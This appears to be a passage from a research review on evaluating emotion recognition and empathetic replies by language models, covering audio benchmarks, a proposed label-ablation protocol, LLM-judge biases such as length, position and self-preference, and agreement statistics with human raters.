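Miller and colleagues had people do the same tasks, with five annotators for each version and 50 items per annotator. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 100% on single sentences and from 88% to 92% on conversations. The lowest scores on single sentences came from non-native English speakers. A score of 62% is 31 correct answers out of 50, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. One listener's failure is therefore weak evidence that a recording contains no usable cue.

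People outperformed the model judges most clearly on conversations, where the weakest annotator scored 88% and the best judge 54.5%. On single sentences, Gemini-3-Pro did about as well as the weakest annotator and far worse than the best one.

Most of the recordings were synthesised, which might have made the emotions sound unnatural. When Miller and colleagues repeated the single-sentence probes with human speech, the pattern of failures was nearly the same.

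Using the same words in both recordings may also make a judge look more reliable than it is. In *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two recordings better fitted a requested speaking style, such as whispering, or whether they were tied. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.8% of the time when the recordings had the same words but only 36.6% when the words differed, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. People scored about 86% when the words were the same and 85% when they differed. A judge that passes a fixed-transcript audit therefore still needs testing on ordinary dialogue.

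### Scoring recognition apart from the reply

The same design works for generators. For *EchoMind*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,137 emotionally neutral scripts and produced most of them in three vocal styles. Models answer multiple-choice questions about the voice and what it implies, then reply to the speaker. Because all the tasks use the same recordings, researchers can check whether a model that missed the sadness in a voice also replied badly to it.

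*EchoChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a voice model of the same name and a benchmark, EchoEval, with 1,000 utterances recorded by 20 professional actors. EchoEval separately scores how well a model perceives the speaker's state, reasons about what the speaker needs, and replies. GPT-4o scores perception by comparing the model's description of the speaker with human-assigned gold labels, so the reply doesn't affect this score.

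Scoring emotion recognition and replies separately shows differences that a reply score alone would hide. The voice model OpenS2S averaged 2.86 out of 10 for recognising emotion and 7.67 for its replies, while Kimi-Audio averaged 6.67 and 6.87. Someone who saw only the reply scores would choose OpenS2S, although it was much worse at recognising how speakers felt.

However, the perception score measures more than emotion recognition. Naming the right emotion earns only 2 of its 10 points, and the rest are for things such as intensity, prosody and the speaker's situation. A model that names the wrong main emotion can still score 5. Accuracy at naming the emotion would be easier to interpret.

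The reply score also depends on the emotion label. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the speaker's emotion along with expert-reviewed notes on what the speaker needs and which strategies would suit, so a reply can still score low because it missed the emotion.

On a subset of EchoEval, the rank correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings was 0.88 for perception, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.83 for replies. Agreement may be highest for perception because the judges have a detailed answer key.

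### Turning the voice into text

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) splits the judge's work among several models. Separate models transcribe the user's speech and the reply, label the user's emotion and other features, and describe the reply's tone of voice. A text model then uses their output to score how well the reply suits the user, from 1 to 5. Because the emotion labels are text, a researcher can correct them and see how much the score changes.

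The figures are Pearson correlations between the scores from several versions of the judge and the ratings of three human experts. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly in step.

| Judge | Emotion items | All items |
|---|---|---|
| Text judge with gold labels for the user | 0.760 | 0.776 |
| Text judge with predicted labels | 0.684 | 0.723 |
| Audio model judging the recordings directly | 0.612 | 0.618 |

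On emotion items, replacing the gold labels with predicted ones lowered the correlation by 0.076, which directly measures how much recognition errors affected the judge. The text judge still did better than the audio model, which often inferred the user's emotion from the words.

These correlations aren't comparable with EchoEval's, because the replies, raters and type of correlation all differ. Like SD-Eval's, they were computed on pooled replies of very different quality. A judge can also rank replies well but still score them too high. On emotion items, the text judge gave three speech-to-speech systems average scores between 3.5 and 3.7, while the experts gave them between 2.4 and 2.7.

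The benchmark also shows why paired items should be kept together. It includes sentences such as "I just bumped into my ex", spoken in a surprised tone and in a sad one. A system that ignores tone often scores 5 on one version and 1 on the other. Its average of 3 is the same as that of a system that gives mediocre replies to both, though the two systems need different fixes.

Text descriptions worked less well in *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which used a five-point scale to rate how empathetic a reply sounds. A model that judged the audio directly ranked the systems in roughly the same order as people did, but its judgements were consistent with theirs in only 43% of cases. Adding a written description of the voice made the judgements worse, because the descriptions tended to be too flattering. Asking for objective descriptions brought the scores closer to the human ones but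 made them too harsh.

The two results are compatible because the descriptions served different purposes. In *ParaS2S*, much of the benefit came from naming the user's emotion, which one word can often do well enough. In *AEQ-Bench*, the text had to convey how warm a voice sounded, which is easy to lose in a description. Yang and colleagues had also trained their labelling models on identical sentences spoken in different styles, so that the words gave no clue to the style. When every sentence in the training data was different, the correlation on emotion items fell from 0.684 to 0.645.

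### A protocol for text

A text-only test can't re-record the same words in a different tone of voice, but it can use an emotion label in place of tone. SD-Eval varied whether the generator saw the label, but not whether the judge did. A fuller test would vary both independently, giving four combinations, and would also include a deliberately wrong label.

The first step is to sort the messages into clear and ambiguous ones. Several people, perhaps five, read exactly what the generator will receive and choose an emotion from the dataset's list. A message could count as clear if at least four of them choose the gold label or one that calls for the same kind of reply. The rest count as ambiguous, even when most readers agree on an emotion other than the gold label. Bollepally and colleagues likewise suggest checking labels against individual messages. The sorting should be finished before anyone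 sees the models' scores, so that nobody is tempted to call a message ambiguous because a favoured model got it wrong.

Replacing the readers with a model is risky. In the test by Jeon and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of recordings on style. It was right on 79% of the pairs where one recording was better, but recognised only 18% of ties. A model that misses ties may also assign one clear emotion to a message that allows several.

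Next, the generator names the speaker's emotion in a separate call, without writing a reply. Researchers can score this answer against the gold label if the message is clear. For ambiguous messages, it makes more sense to ask for a probability for each emotion and compare the probabilities with the readers' choices.

The same generator then writes four replies to each message: one with no label, one with the label it predicted, one with the gold label and one with a wrong label. The wrong label should call for a different reply, so "lonely" could be replaced with "content", but replacing "afraid" with "terrified" would change too little. The rest of the prompt stays the same and should include an instruction to consider the speaker's feelings, because otherwise a label might help just by drawing attention to them.

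A prompt that includes the emotion label shouldn't also include advice on how to respond. *ER-EDF* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice system that detects the speaker's emotion and then selects a strategy, such as calming an angry speaker. Its main comparison adds the emotion history and the strategy at the same time, so it can't show how much the label contributed.

Finally, the judge scores every reply twice in separate calls, once with the gold label and once without it. It never sees the wrong label and is never told which label the generator had. For 300 messages, the whole test takes 300 calls to name the emotions, 1,200 to write replies and 2,400 to judge them.

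### Reading the differences

Suppose half the messages are clear and half are ambiguous, and the judge gives these average scores out of 10. The numbers are invented.

| Label given to the generator | Clear, judge has label | Clear, judge has no label | Ambiguous, judge has label | Ambiguous, judge has no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Predicted | 7.2 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
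| Gold | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Wrong | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 6.4 |

Each of the following differences changes one thing at a time. The first three use the scores from the judge that has the label.

| Comparison | Clear | Ambiguous | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label minus predicted label | +0.5 | +3.2 | The cost of predicting the wrong emotion |
| Predicted label minus no label | +0.8 | −0.4 | The effect of stating the generator's own guess |
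| Gold label minus wrong label | +4.6 | +4.8 | How strongly the replies follow the label |
| Replies written without a label: judge with label minus judge without | −0.2 | −2.0 | The change in the judge |

On clear messages, recognition errors lowered this generator's score by 0.5 points, while including its own guess in the prompt raised it by 0.8. The generator evidently recognised many emotions when asked but made too little use of them when replying, much as Gemini-3-Pro did in the audit. Prompting it to name the emotion before it replies would therefore help more than improving its emotion recognition.

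The 4.6-point drop with a wrong label shows that the generator uses labels. These messages make the emotion plain, so a better generator would give more weight to the speaker's words when the label contradicts them. This is a concern for products that give their generator labels from an unreliable emotion detector.

On ambiguous messages, replies scored 3.2 points lower with predicted labels than with gold labels, mostly because there is a limit to how well a generator can score without the gold label, not because it recognizes emotions poorly. Stating the guess lowered the score by 0.4 points, possibly because the generator committed to one emotion and stopped asking open questions.

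The two judge columns for ambiguous messages lead to opposite conclusions. When the judge is given the label, it scores gold-label replies 2.8 points higher than replies written without a label. When it isn't, it scores gold-label replies 0.5 points lower than replies written without a label, and about the same as wrong-label replies. The gold label therefore improves scores only when the judge has the label too. Finding out whether speakers would notice the benefit requires asking them.

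An evaluation that hid the label from the generator, showed it to the judge and averaged all the messages would report a score of 5.7. Giving the generator the gold label would raise the score to about 7.8. This difference of roughly 2 points overstates the generator's failure to recognise emotions, because about two-thirds of it comes from ambiguous messages, and only 0.5 of the 1.3 points lost on clear messages come from predicting the wrong emotion.

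## Which replies judges favour for the wrong reasons

Comparing scores for replies generated with and without emotion labels works only if the judge scores how well each reply responds to the speaker's feelings. Suppose a generator writes longer replies when its prompt contains an emotion label. If the judge favours long replies, the label will seem to improve them more than it does. A generator that hasn't recognised the emotion can also use warm phrases that suit almost anyone, and if the judge rewards those phrases, its scores will hide the failure.

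Researchers first described several such biases in general chat. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the 2023 paper that introduced the chat assistant benchmark MT-Bench reported that model judges agreed well with people but also favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judge had written them. Each bias may be larger or smaller when the judge is rating empathy. For example, a warm tone doesn't make a factual answer more correct, but it is part of what an empathy judge is supposed to rate.

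### The order of the replies

A judge that chooses between two replies may favour whichever comes first in the prompt. To test for this, researchers run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the replies. A judge without this bias picks the same reply both times.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, shows that position bias varies with the criterion. When judging relevance, the models chose whichever reply came first in 17.9% of comparisons and whichever came second in 2.9%. For naturalness, the figures were 13.2% and 8.6%. On spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first reply by 4.74%, while people showed little preference for either position. There appears to be no published measurement of position bias in judgements of empathy.

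Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and leaves some contradictory verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, the judges were consistent in only 61.9% of relevance comparisons, so counting every inconsistent pair as a tie would leave more than a third without a winner. Shuffling the order at random needs no extra calls and stops one system from benefiting overall, but many individual verdicts will still be wrong, which matters if a generator is trained on them.

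Scoring one reply at a time avoids this problem, but the order of the criteria in a rubric and the position of a score among the options can also affect the result, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). These biases come from the prompt, so switching to another judge model does not remove them.

### Length

A longer reply may deserve a higher score because it has more room to name feelings and mention details, so it is hard to tell whether a judge is simply favouring length. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, found that longer replies received higher flattery scores, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 within one type of prompt. Either the judges responded to length or the longer replies contained more praise. On prompts that invited praise for the user, the correlation was −0.16 because the most flattering replies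 were short and effusive, so the judges can't have been responding only to length.

*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how reply length affects empathy scores. Jisun found a pattern in the internal activations of a small model, Gemma 2 9B, that tracked cognitive empathy, and removed it while the model replied to 50 prompts. The replies shrank from about 100 words to 66. Removing the pattern lowered GPT-4o's cognitive empathy score by 0.40 points on a 1-to-7 scale, compared with removing random patterns. After adjusting for length, the drop was only 0.13 points and could have been chance.

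About two-thirds of the apparent loss of understanding was therefore associated with shorter replies. But the replies may also have become less understanding. A small classifier trained on EPITOME reads only the first 64 tokens of a reply. Its scores fell by 0.20 points on a scale from 0 to 2, and adjusting for length barely changed this. Adjusting for length can also hide a real difference if a reply shows less understanding because it omits a sentence about the speaker.

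Like model judges, people often favour longer replies. In *MTalk-Bench*, the preference for length was 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people, so people shared most of the judges' preference. *PRIMEAPE* better isolates the judges' extra preference for length by looking at pairs that people called a tie but the judge did not. In those pairs, the judge picked the longer reply 68.7% of the time.

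Recipients of empathetic replies may care less about length. In *SENSE-7* (2025), people rated the empathy of chatbots they had just talked to. Length had no significant effect on the ratings in 695 conversations, even though the chatbots' average reply length ranged from about 650 to 1,830 characters. A judge that rewarded length there would have matched the users' ratings less closely.

The effect of length can be much larger on factual questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to doctors' medical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. Completeness was one of the criteria, so the judges were probably right to reward some of the extra length. The figure is a poor guide to how much length matters when models judge short replies to a lonely person.

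One possible correction is a length penalty in the judge's prompt. The judge in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) must reduce a winning reply's margin if the reply has 300 to 480 words, and apply a stricter penalty if it is longer, on the grounds that long replies can burden a distressed person. This does not affect a 150-word reply that beats a 30-word one only because it is longer, and it may penalise a long reply that the speaker would have welcomed.

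Another option is to compare only replies of similar length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests other biases on pairs in which the rejected reply is at most twice as long as the chosen one. In an evaluation of generators, such a limit would discard many comparisons between a system that writes long replies and one that writes short replies, which may be the ones a developer needs.

### Stock phrases of warmth

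Language models tend to express empathy in much the same way each time. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes this using ten "tactics", which are things a phrase can do for the person seeking support. The examples below apply these tactics to the speaker in the flat.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that." |
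| Empowerment | "You'll get through this." |
| Validation | "It's normal to feel that way." |
| Information | "Many people need time to adjust to living alone." |
| Paraphrasing | "It sounds like the flat feels different now." |
| Reappraisal | "This could be a fresh start." |
| Self-disclosure | "My sister moved out last year too." |
| Advice | "You could invite a friend round." |
| Assistance | "I can come over on Sunday." |
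| Questioning | "How are you feeling about it?" |

The first study used 101 support-seeking posts from Reddit. Three models and 27 people with a background in psychology replied to them, and 500 raters who didn't know who had written each reply scored its empathy from 1 to 5. Human replies averaged 3.71, while the models' replies averaged 4.14 (Llama 3.1), 4.18 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 4.20 (Qwen2.5). Length can't easily explain the difference, because the human replies averaged 234 words, while Llama's averaged 147 and Qwen's 166. GPT-4 Turbo's replies also averaged 234 words, despite an instruction not to exceed 150, so a word limit in the prompt doesn't reliably equalise length.

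Most of the models' replies followed one template. They paraphrased and validated what the person had said, sometimes after expressing sympathy, and then alternated between advice or information and more reassurance. The full template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones.

Gueorguieva and colleagues then tested the template on 1,000 new posts, with newer models and popular Reddit comments as the human replies. It matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6.4% of the comments. The match rate for human replies had been 40% in the earlier test, and it probably fell partly because the writers were different. In the new sample, 68.2% of the comments shared a personal experience, which the template doesn't include.

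Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the tactics in this larger sample. The researchers tested it on all 593 replies from the first study, which people had already labelled. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70. It was good at identifying assistance (0.91) and advice (0.84) but weaker on validation (0.59) and reappraisal (0.45). Confusing paraphrasing with validation at the start of a reply would not affect whether it matched the template, which allows both there in any order. Still, the match rates in the second study are less certain than those in the first.

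A judge that gives these replies high scores may share a human preference. The raters liked the models' replies without knowing their source, so favouring them is not an error if the aim is to predict how outsiders rate a single reply. But the study did not test whether the template caused the high ratings. Nearly all the models' replies used it, so there are few untemplated ones for comparison. The human replies would be more informative, since only 40% of them matched the template.

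Favouring the template can be a serious error when the aim is to judge whether a reply suits a particular speaker. "I'm sorry to hear that. It's completely normal to feel a gap when someone moves out" may comfort a speaker who feels lonely, but it is wrong for one who feels relieved. Gueorguieva and colleagues also suggest that people may notice the pattern only after several conversations, which ratings of single replies cannot capture.

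A swap test can show how much a judge relies on stock phrases. The researcher attaches a reply to someone else's message and asks the judge to score it again. If a reply about someone's brother scores nearly the same under a message about a failed exam, the judge is rewarding phrases that fit anywhere. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind in medicine, in which long answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions.

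Warmth does not always raise a judge's score. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), researchers trained three models to write more warmly and had GPT-4o rate their answers to counselling questions. The empathy scores rose by 0.14 for Llama and 0.09 for DeepSeek but fell by 0.39 for Qwen3. The test contained only 100 distinct questions, so the two small gains may mean little.

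*EMPA* (2026), a framework for judging empathy over whole conversations, instructs its judge to put substance over surface and to look for formulaic phrases and piled-up metaphors. This could lower the scores for stock warmth, but a strict judge might also mark down a plain "I'm so sorry" when that is all the speaker needs.

### Replies from the judge's own family

A judge may also favour its own replies or those of related models from the same developer. It can do this without recognising the author. One explanation is that models rate text more highly when it resembles what they would have written.

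A judge may pick its own reply because that reply really is better, so Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other judges gave the same answer. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers highest, so its bias was only 0.97 places.

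Hiding the models' names did not prevent family bias. On the 200 questions that Ansari and colleagues tested both ways, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the rubric also made little difference. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no family bias when judges graded exam answers against a detailed rubric, but nearly all of that rubric's effect came from its official answer, which an emotional message does not have.

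Complaint handling is closer to emotional support. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored simulated conversations with dissatisfied customers. After the researchers adjusted for how each judge used the scale, every judge favoured models from its own family most. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Oracle*, tested empathy itself. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each wrote 156 short speeches telling a patient about a diagnosis, and each then rated both sets from 1 to 3. These are the average scores for affective empathy:

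| Judge | GPT-4o's speeches | Claude's speeches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.68 | 2.35 |
| Claude 3.7 | 2.34 | 2.08 |

Most of the apparent self-preference in Yao and colleagues' results comes from GPT-4o's leniency and a preference for GPT-4o's speeches that both judges shared. The paper concludes that GPT-4o inflates its own ratings and Claude deflates its own. But GPT-4o was more lenient towards both sets of speeches, and both judges preferred GPT-4o's, by 0.33 and 0.26 points. If the judges favoured their own families, those two gaps would differ, and they differ by only about 0.08 points.

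Each judge rated its own speeches higher on cognitive empathy, GPT-4o by 0.03 points and Claude by 0.11, although GPT-4o's difference could be due to chance. Two judges are too few to show which of them is biased, so a third from another developer would help.

In the same study, GPT-4o gave speeches for children and older adults affective scores 0.26 points higher than speeches for middle-aged patients, whether Claude or GPT-4o had written them. When Claude judged the same speeches, the difference was 0.03 points for its own and 0.17 for GPT-4o's, and neither was statistically significant. The age pattern in Claude's speeches therefore seems to depend largely on the judge.

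Claude's speeches for patients with a medical degree scored about half a point lower than those for patients with a high school education or less, whichever model judged them. Claude probably wrote less emotional speeches for people with medical training, but the judges also read the patient's description, so their own bias may have affected the scores. To isolate that bias, researchers would need to keep the speech fixed and change only the patient's age or education in the judge's prompt.

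The usual remedy for family bias is to use judges from several developers, or at least one judge unrelated to any generator, at some extra cost. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) checked a Claude judge's empathy scores against overall ratings from four other models on 50 conversations. The rank correlations ranged from 0.47 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.73 for another Claude model. This makes it less likely that the scores reflect one model's odd preferences, but the models would also agree if they all favoured the same template.

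### Leniency and scores near the top

A lenient judge gives high scores to everyone. Correlation does not detect this, because adding a point to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges on essays marked out of 1,000. Their correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their leniency differed by up to 219 points. People can be lenient too. Kumar and colleagues found that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathic communication.

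If the same judge scores every system and its scores aren't crowded at the top of the scale, leniency has little effect on comparisons between systems. Researchers can also standardise the scores by subtracting each judge's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardised scores show only how a reply compares with that judge's average, not whether it was good.

Standardising cannot help once most replies have the top score. She, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *EmplifAI*, generated Japanese conversations between supporters and people with chronic illnesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 100 conversations from each system on seven qualities, and three crowdworkers rated each one as well. The GPT model, o3-pro, averaged between 4.97 and 5 out of 5 from Gemini on every quality, while its human averages ranged from 3.87 to 4.57. The results for general empathy show the problem:

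| System | Gemini judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.00 | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek | 4.25 | 4.04 |
| LLM-jp, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 |
| Swallow, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 |

People saw no difference between GPT and DeepSeek, but Gemini scored them 0.75 points apart. Gemini also scored the two weaker systems lower than people did, so it was not uniformly lenient. It exaggerated the differences between systems until its scores reached the top of the scale.

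An average of 4.97 over 100 conversations means the judge deducted three points in total. A better system could gain only those three points, and a difference between 4.97 and 4.99 could come from just two conversations. When every conversation gets a 5, the scores don't show which ones are better. She and colleagues could not calculate a correlation with the human ratings for three of GPT's seven qualities, and the correlations for the other four were between −0.04 and 0.16. For DeepSeek, whose scores had room to vary, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.79.

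She and her colleagues examined the conversations on which Gemini and the crowdworkers disagreed most. GPT's replies were polite and constructive, and Gemini identified no faults in them, but the crowdworkers wanted more acknowledgement of the patient's distress before any attempt to fix it. Gemini's later explanations were consistent with this account.

Scores near the maximum can also make an emotion label look useless. If replies written without the label already average 4.9 out of 5, replies written with it can average at most 0.1 higher, however much better they are. Researchers can allow for a larger difference by choosing harder messages or defining the top score more strictly, but they then have to rescore the earlier systems. They could instead have the judge compare the best replies in pairs, although this brings back the bias from presentation order.

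### One score spreading to the others

The close correlations between Hu and colleagues' criteria may partly reflect a halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression of a reply influences the reply's score on each criterion. The clearest way to test for this is to change one quality of a reply and keep the others fixed. For example, a researcher could add spelling mistakes to "The evenings must be quiet without him" and check whether the empathy score falls along with the fluency score.

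When Jisun removed the pattern linked to cognitive empathy, GPT-4o's score for affective empathy also fell, by 0.24 points, while the classifier's affective score stayed near its maximum. GPT-4o may have scored the replies as less warm because they showed less understanding, or because they were shorter.

In *EmplifAI*, Gemini's average scores for DeepSeek on seven criteria differed by at most 0.21 points, compared with 0.56 for people's scores, which is consistent with a halo effect. But its averages for the fine-tuned LLM-jp ranged from 2.40 for emotion-specific empathy to 3.90 for fluency, a wider range than people's, so Gemini evidently distinguished bland but fluent Japanese from empathy.

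Human scores for different qualities can be just as hard to separate. Users in *SENSE-7* rated seven dimensions of empathy, and their ratings were so consistent across the dimensions (0.961, where 1 is perfect) that they hardly distinguished between them. The dimensions may really rise and fall together, but if the ratings contain a halo effect, a judge that reproduces it will appear more accurate.

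A judge that considers one criterion at a time, as in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, may still show a halo effect because it reads the whole reply.

Adding up separate scores creates another problem when one quality depends on another. "Congratulations, you must love having the place to yourself!" could earn points for tailoring the reply to a feeling, even if the speaker doesn't feel that way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls this false credit. A rubric can prevent it by awarding those points only if the judge first confirms that the message is consistent with the feeling. But one mistake then affects several scores. If the judge wrongly decides that the speaker can only be lonely, a reply that suits a relieved speaker loses all of those points.

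## How closely judges agree with experts, crowdworkers and one another

Researchers usually check a judge by having people score some of the same replies and comparing the scores. The meaning of a result such as 0.6 depends on the statistic, who the people were, and whether it measures agreement on single replies or on whole systems.

### Correlation, kappa and alpha

A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with people's scores and still be too lenient. If people score four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the judge scores every reply one point too high.

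Cohen's kappa measures whether two raters give the same scores more often than chance would produce. For rating scales, researchers often use quadratically weighted kappa, which squares each difference, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss:

κ = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² O(i, j)] / [Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)]

O(i, j) is the share of replies that the first rater scores i and the second scores j. E(i, j) is the share expected by chance, which is the proportion of replies the first rater scores i times the proportion the second scores j. The upper sum is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same reply. The lower sum is the average squared difference when every score from one rater is paired with every score from the other.

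In the example, the judge always scores one point higher than the human, so the sum in the numerator is 1. Pairing each of the four human scores with each of the judge's four gives 16 squared differences, which add up to 56 and average 3.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. Subtracting one point from all the judge's scores would raise kappa to 1.

*Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (Hasan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more extreme case, in which a model predicts 1, 2 and 3 where the true scores are 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is again 1, but weighted kappa is 0.08.

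Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as kappa, one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, but it works with any number of raters and with missing scores. Its chance disagreement comes from the pooled scores of all raters. With squared differences, alpha is also 0.71 for the four-reply example.

People also differ in strictness. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far a chatbot had recognised a user's delusion. One averaged 2.47, while the others averaged 2.09 to 2.21. That rater's weighted kappa with the others was about 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three.

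Kappa and alpha can also be low when raters hardly ever disagree. Suppose two raters both call 90 of 100 replies appropriate, and each rejects a different five of the remaining ten. They agree on 90% of replies. Since each accepts 95%, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. In the study of delusions, alpha was negative for four chatbots whose scores barely changed, even though raters agreed on these chatbots most.

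### Experts, crowdworkers and models on 200 conversations

Kumar and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of judges with people on empathy itself. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, and each dataset has its own questions. EmpatheticDialogues and EPITOME have three questions each, which appear earlier. Perceived Empathy has nine, and Lend an Ear, a new dataset of people trying to support a partner with a problem at work, has six. The paper calls these 21 questions sub-components.

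Three experts in communication answered every question for every conversation in the matching dataset. Crowdworkers also rated the conversations, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The three models agreed fairly well with one another (a median alpha of 0.60), so the main comparison uses only Gemini.

The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median score. Between crowdworkers and experts, the 2025 preprint reports a median of 0.33 in one place and 0.20 in another. The individual values in its table have a median of 0.33.

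The medians hide large differences between questions:

| Question | Pairs of experts | Gemini and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Emotional support (Perceived Empathy) | 0.59 to 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
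| Feeling understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Empathy (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Relevance (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Agreement was high when the wording of a reply left little room for interpretation. For example, both an expert and a model can identify "Is it lonely without him, or are you glad of the space?" as a question that explores the speaker's feelings. It is harder to judge whether "The evenings must be quiet without him" shows real understanding, and experts often disagreed with one another on such judgments.

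Across the 21 questions, Gemini tended to agree more with the experts where they agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.67). Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, said in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." The table generally fits that claim, but in its last three rows the experts agreed moderately well with one another and Gemini did not agree with them.

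The comparison of 0.60 with 0.58 also favors Gemini somewhat, because the 0.58 compares one expert with another, while the 0.60 compares Gemini with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one of them. In *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of crisis support, for example, the panel of three judges had an average kappa of 0.73 with individual clinicians but 0.82 with the clinicians' majority verdict. Comparing Gemini with each expert separately would be fairer.

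The comparison with crowdworkers was also uneven. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Groh says language models are "substantially better at it than a typical person". But Gemini's prompt included a guide to good empathic communication and three conversations the experts had already scored. Some crowdworkers had training or examples, but those examples did not show them how these experts used the scale. The gap between Gemini and the crowdworkers therefore reflects differences in instruction as well as ability.

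The experts co-wrote the paper and had little joint training. In communication research, coders normally practise together until they agree. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard the experts' agreement as a lower limit on what experts could achieve. A model that matches it may still fall short of experts who had trained together.

### Where the model and the experts parted

On relevance, the question about appropriateness, Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.23. This was well below both the experts' agreement with one another (0.44 to 0.58) and the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts (0.56). On the EmpatheticDialogues question about empathy, Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.35.

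These two results are uncertain. The preprint's supplement lists another set of results for Gemini with the same style of prompt, in which both figures are 0.45. GPT-4o's agreement on relevance was 0.30 and Claude's was 0.47. Each figure comes from only 50 conversations, so a few different scores could change it noticeably. The safest conclusion is that the models' agreement with experts on appropriateness was between poor and moderate.

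The failure on dismissed emotions is much more consistent across models and prompts. In the supplement, all three models scored between 0.11 and 0.14 on this question, and between 0.05 and 0.11 when the prompt asked them to reason first.

One reply in the dataset began "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered it dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker also called it dismissive, but others thought it validated the speaker's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, whereas no two experts disagreed in that way.

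A judge that misses dismissiveness will not reliably catch replies like "Congratulations, you must love having the place to yourself!" to a lonely speaker. The wording is friendly, but the reply does harm by overriding what the person feels.

Kumar and colleagues sampled only EmpatheticDialogues conversations with negative labels, such as sadness, fear and shame, so their study provides little evidence about ambiguous messages whose speaker might be either lonely or relieved. Gemini also received the conversations without the gold emotion label. Its agreement with the experts shows that they read the words alike, but both could still have misread how the speaker felt.

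The overall median is also a little misleading because it counts near-identical questions separately, such as those about feeling "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted". Nine of the 21 questions come from Perceived Empathy, and the experts' answers to eight of those overlapped so heavily that the questions were largely redundant.

### What the people seeking support thought

For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, the people who had asked for support also rated how the reply made them feel. Their ratings agreed better with those of crowdworkers (a median weighted kappa of 0.33) than with those of experts (0.11). Gemini's ratings were closest to the experts', but Kumar and colleagues do not report how well Gemini matched the recipients.

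One reading is that ordinary people know better than experts what comforts other ordinary people. A crowdworker and the person who received the reply may both give credit for a clumsy but well-meant attempt, while an expert marks it down for the clumsiness.

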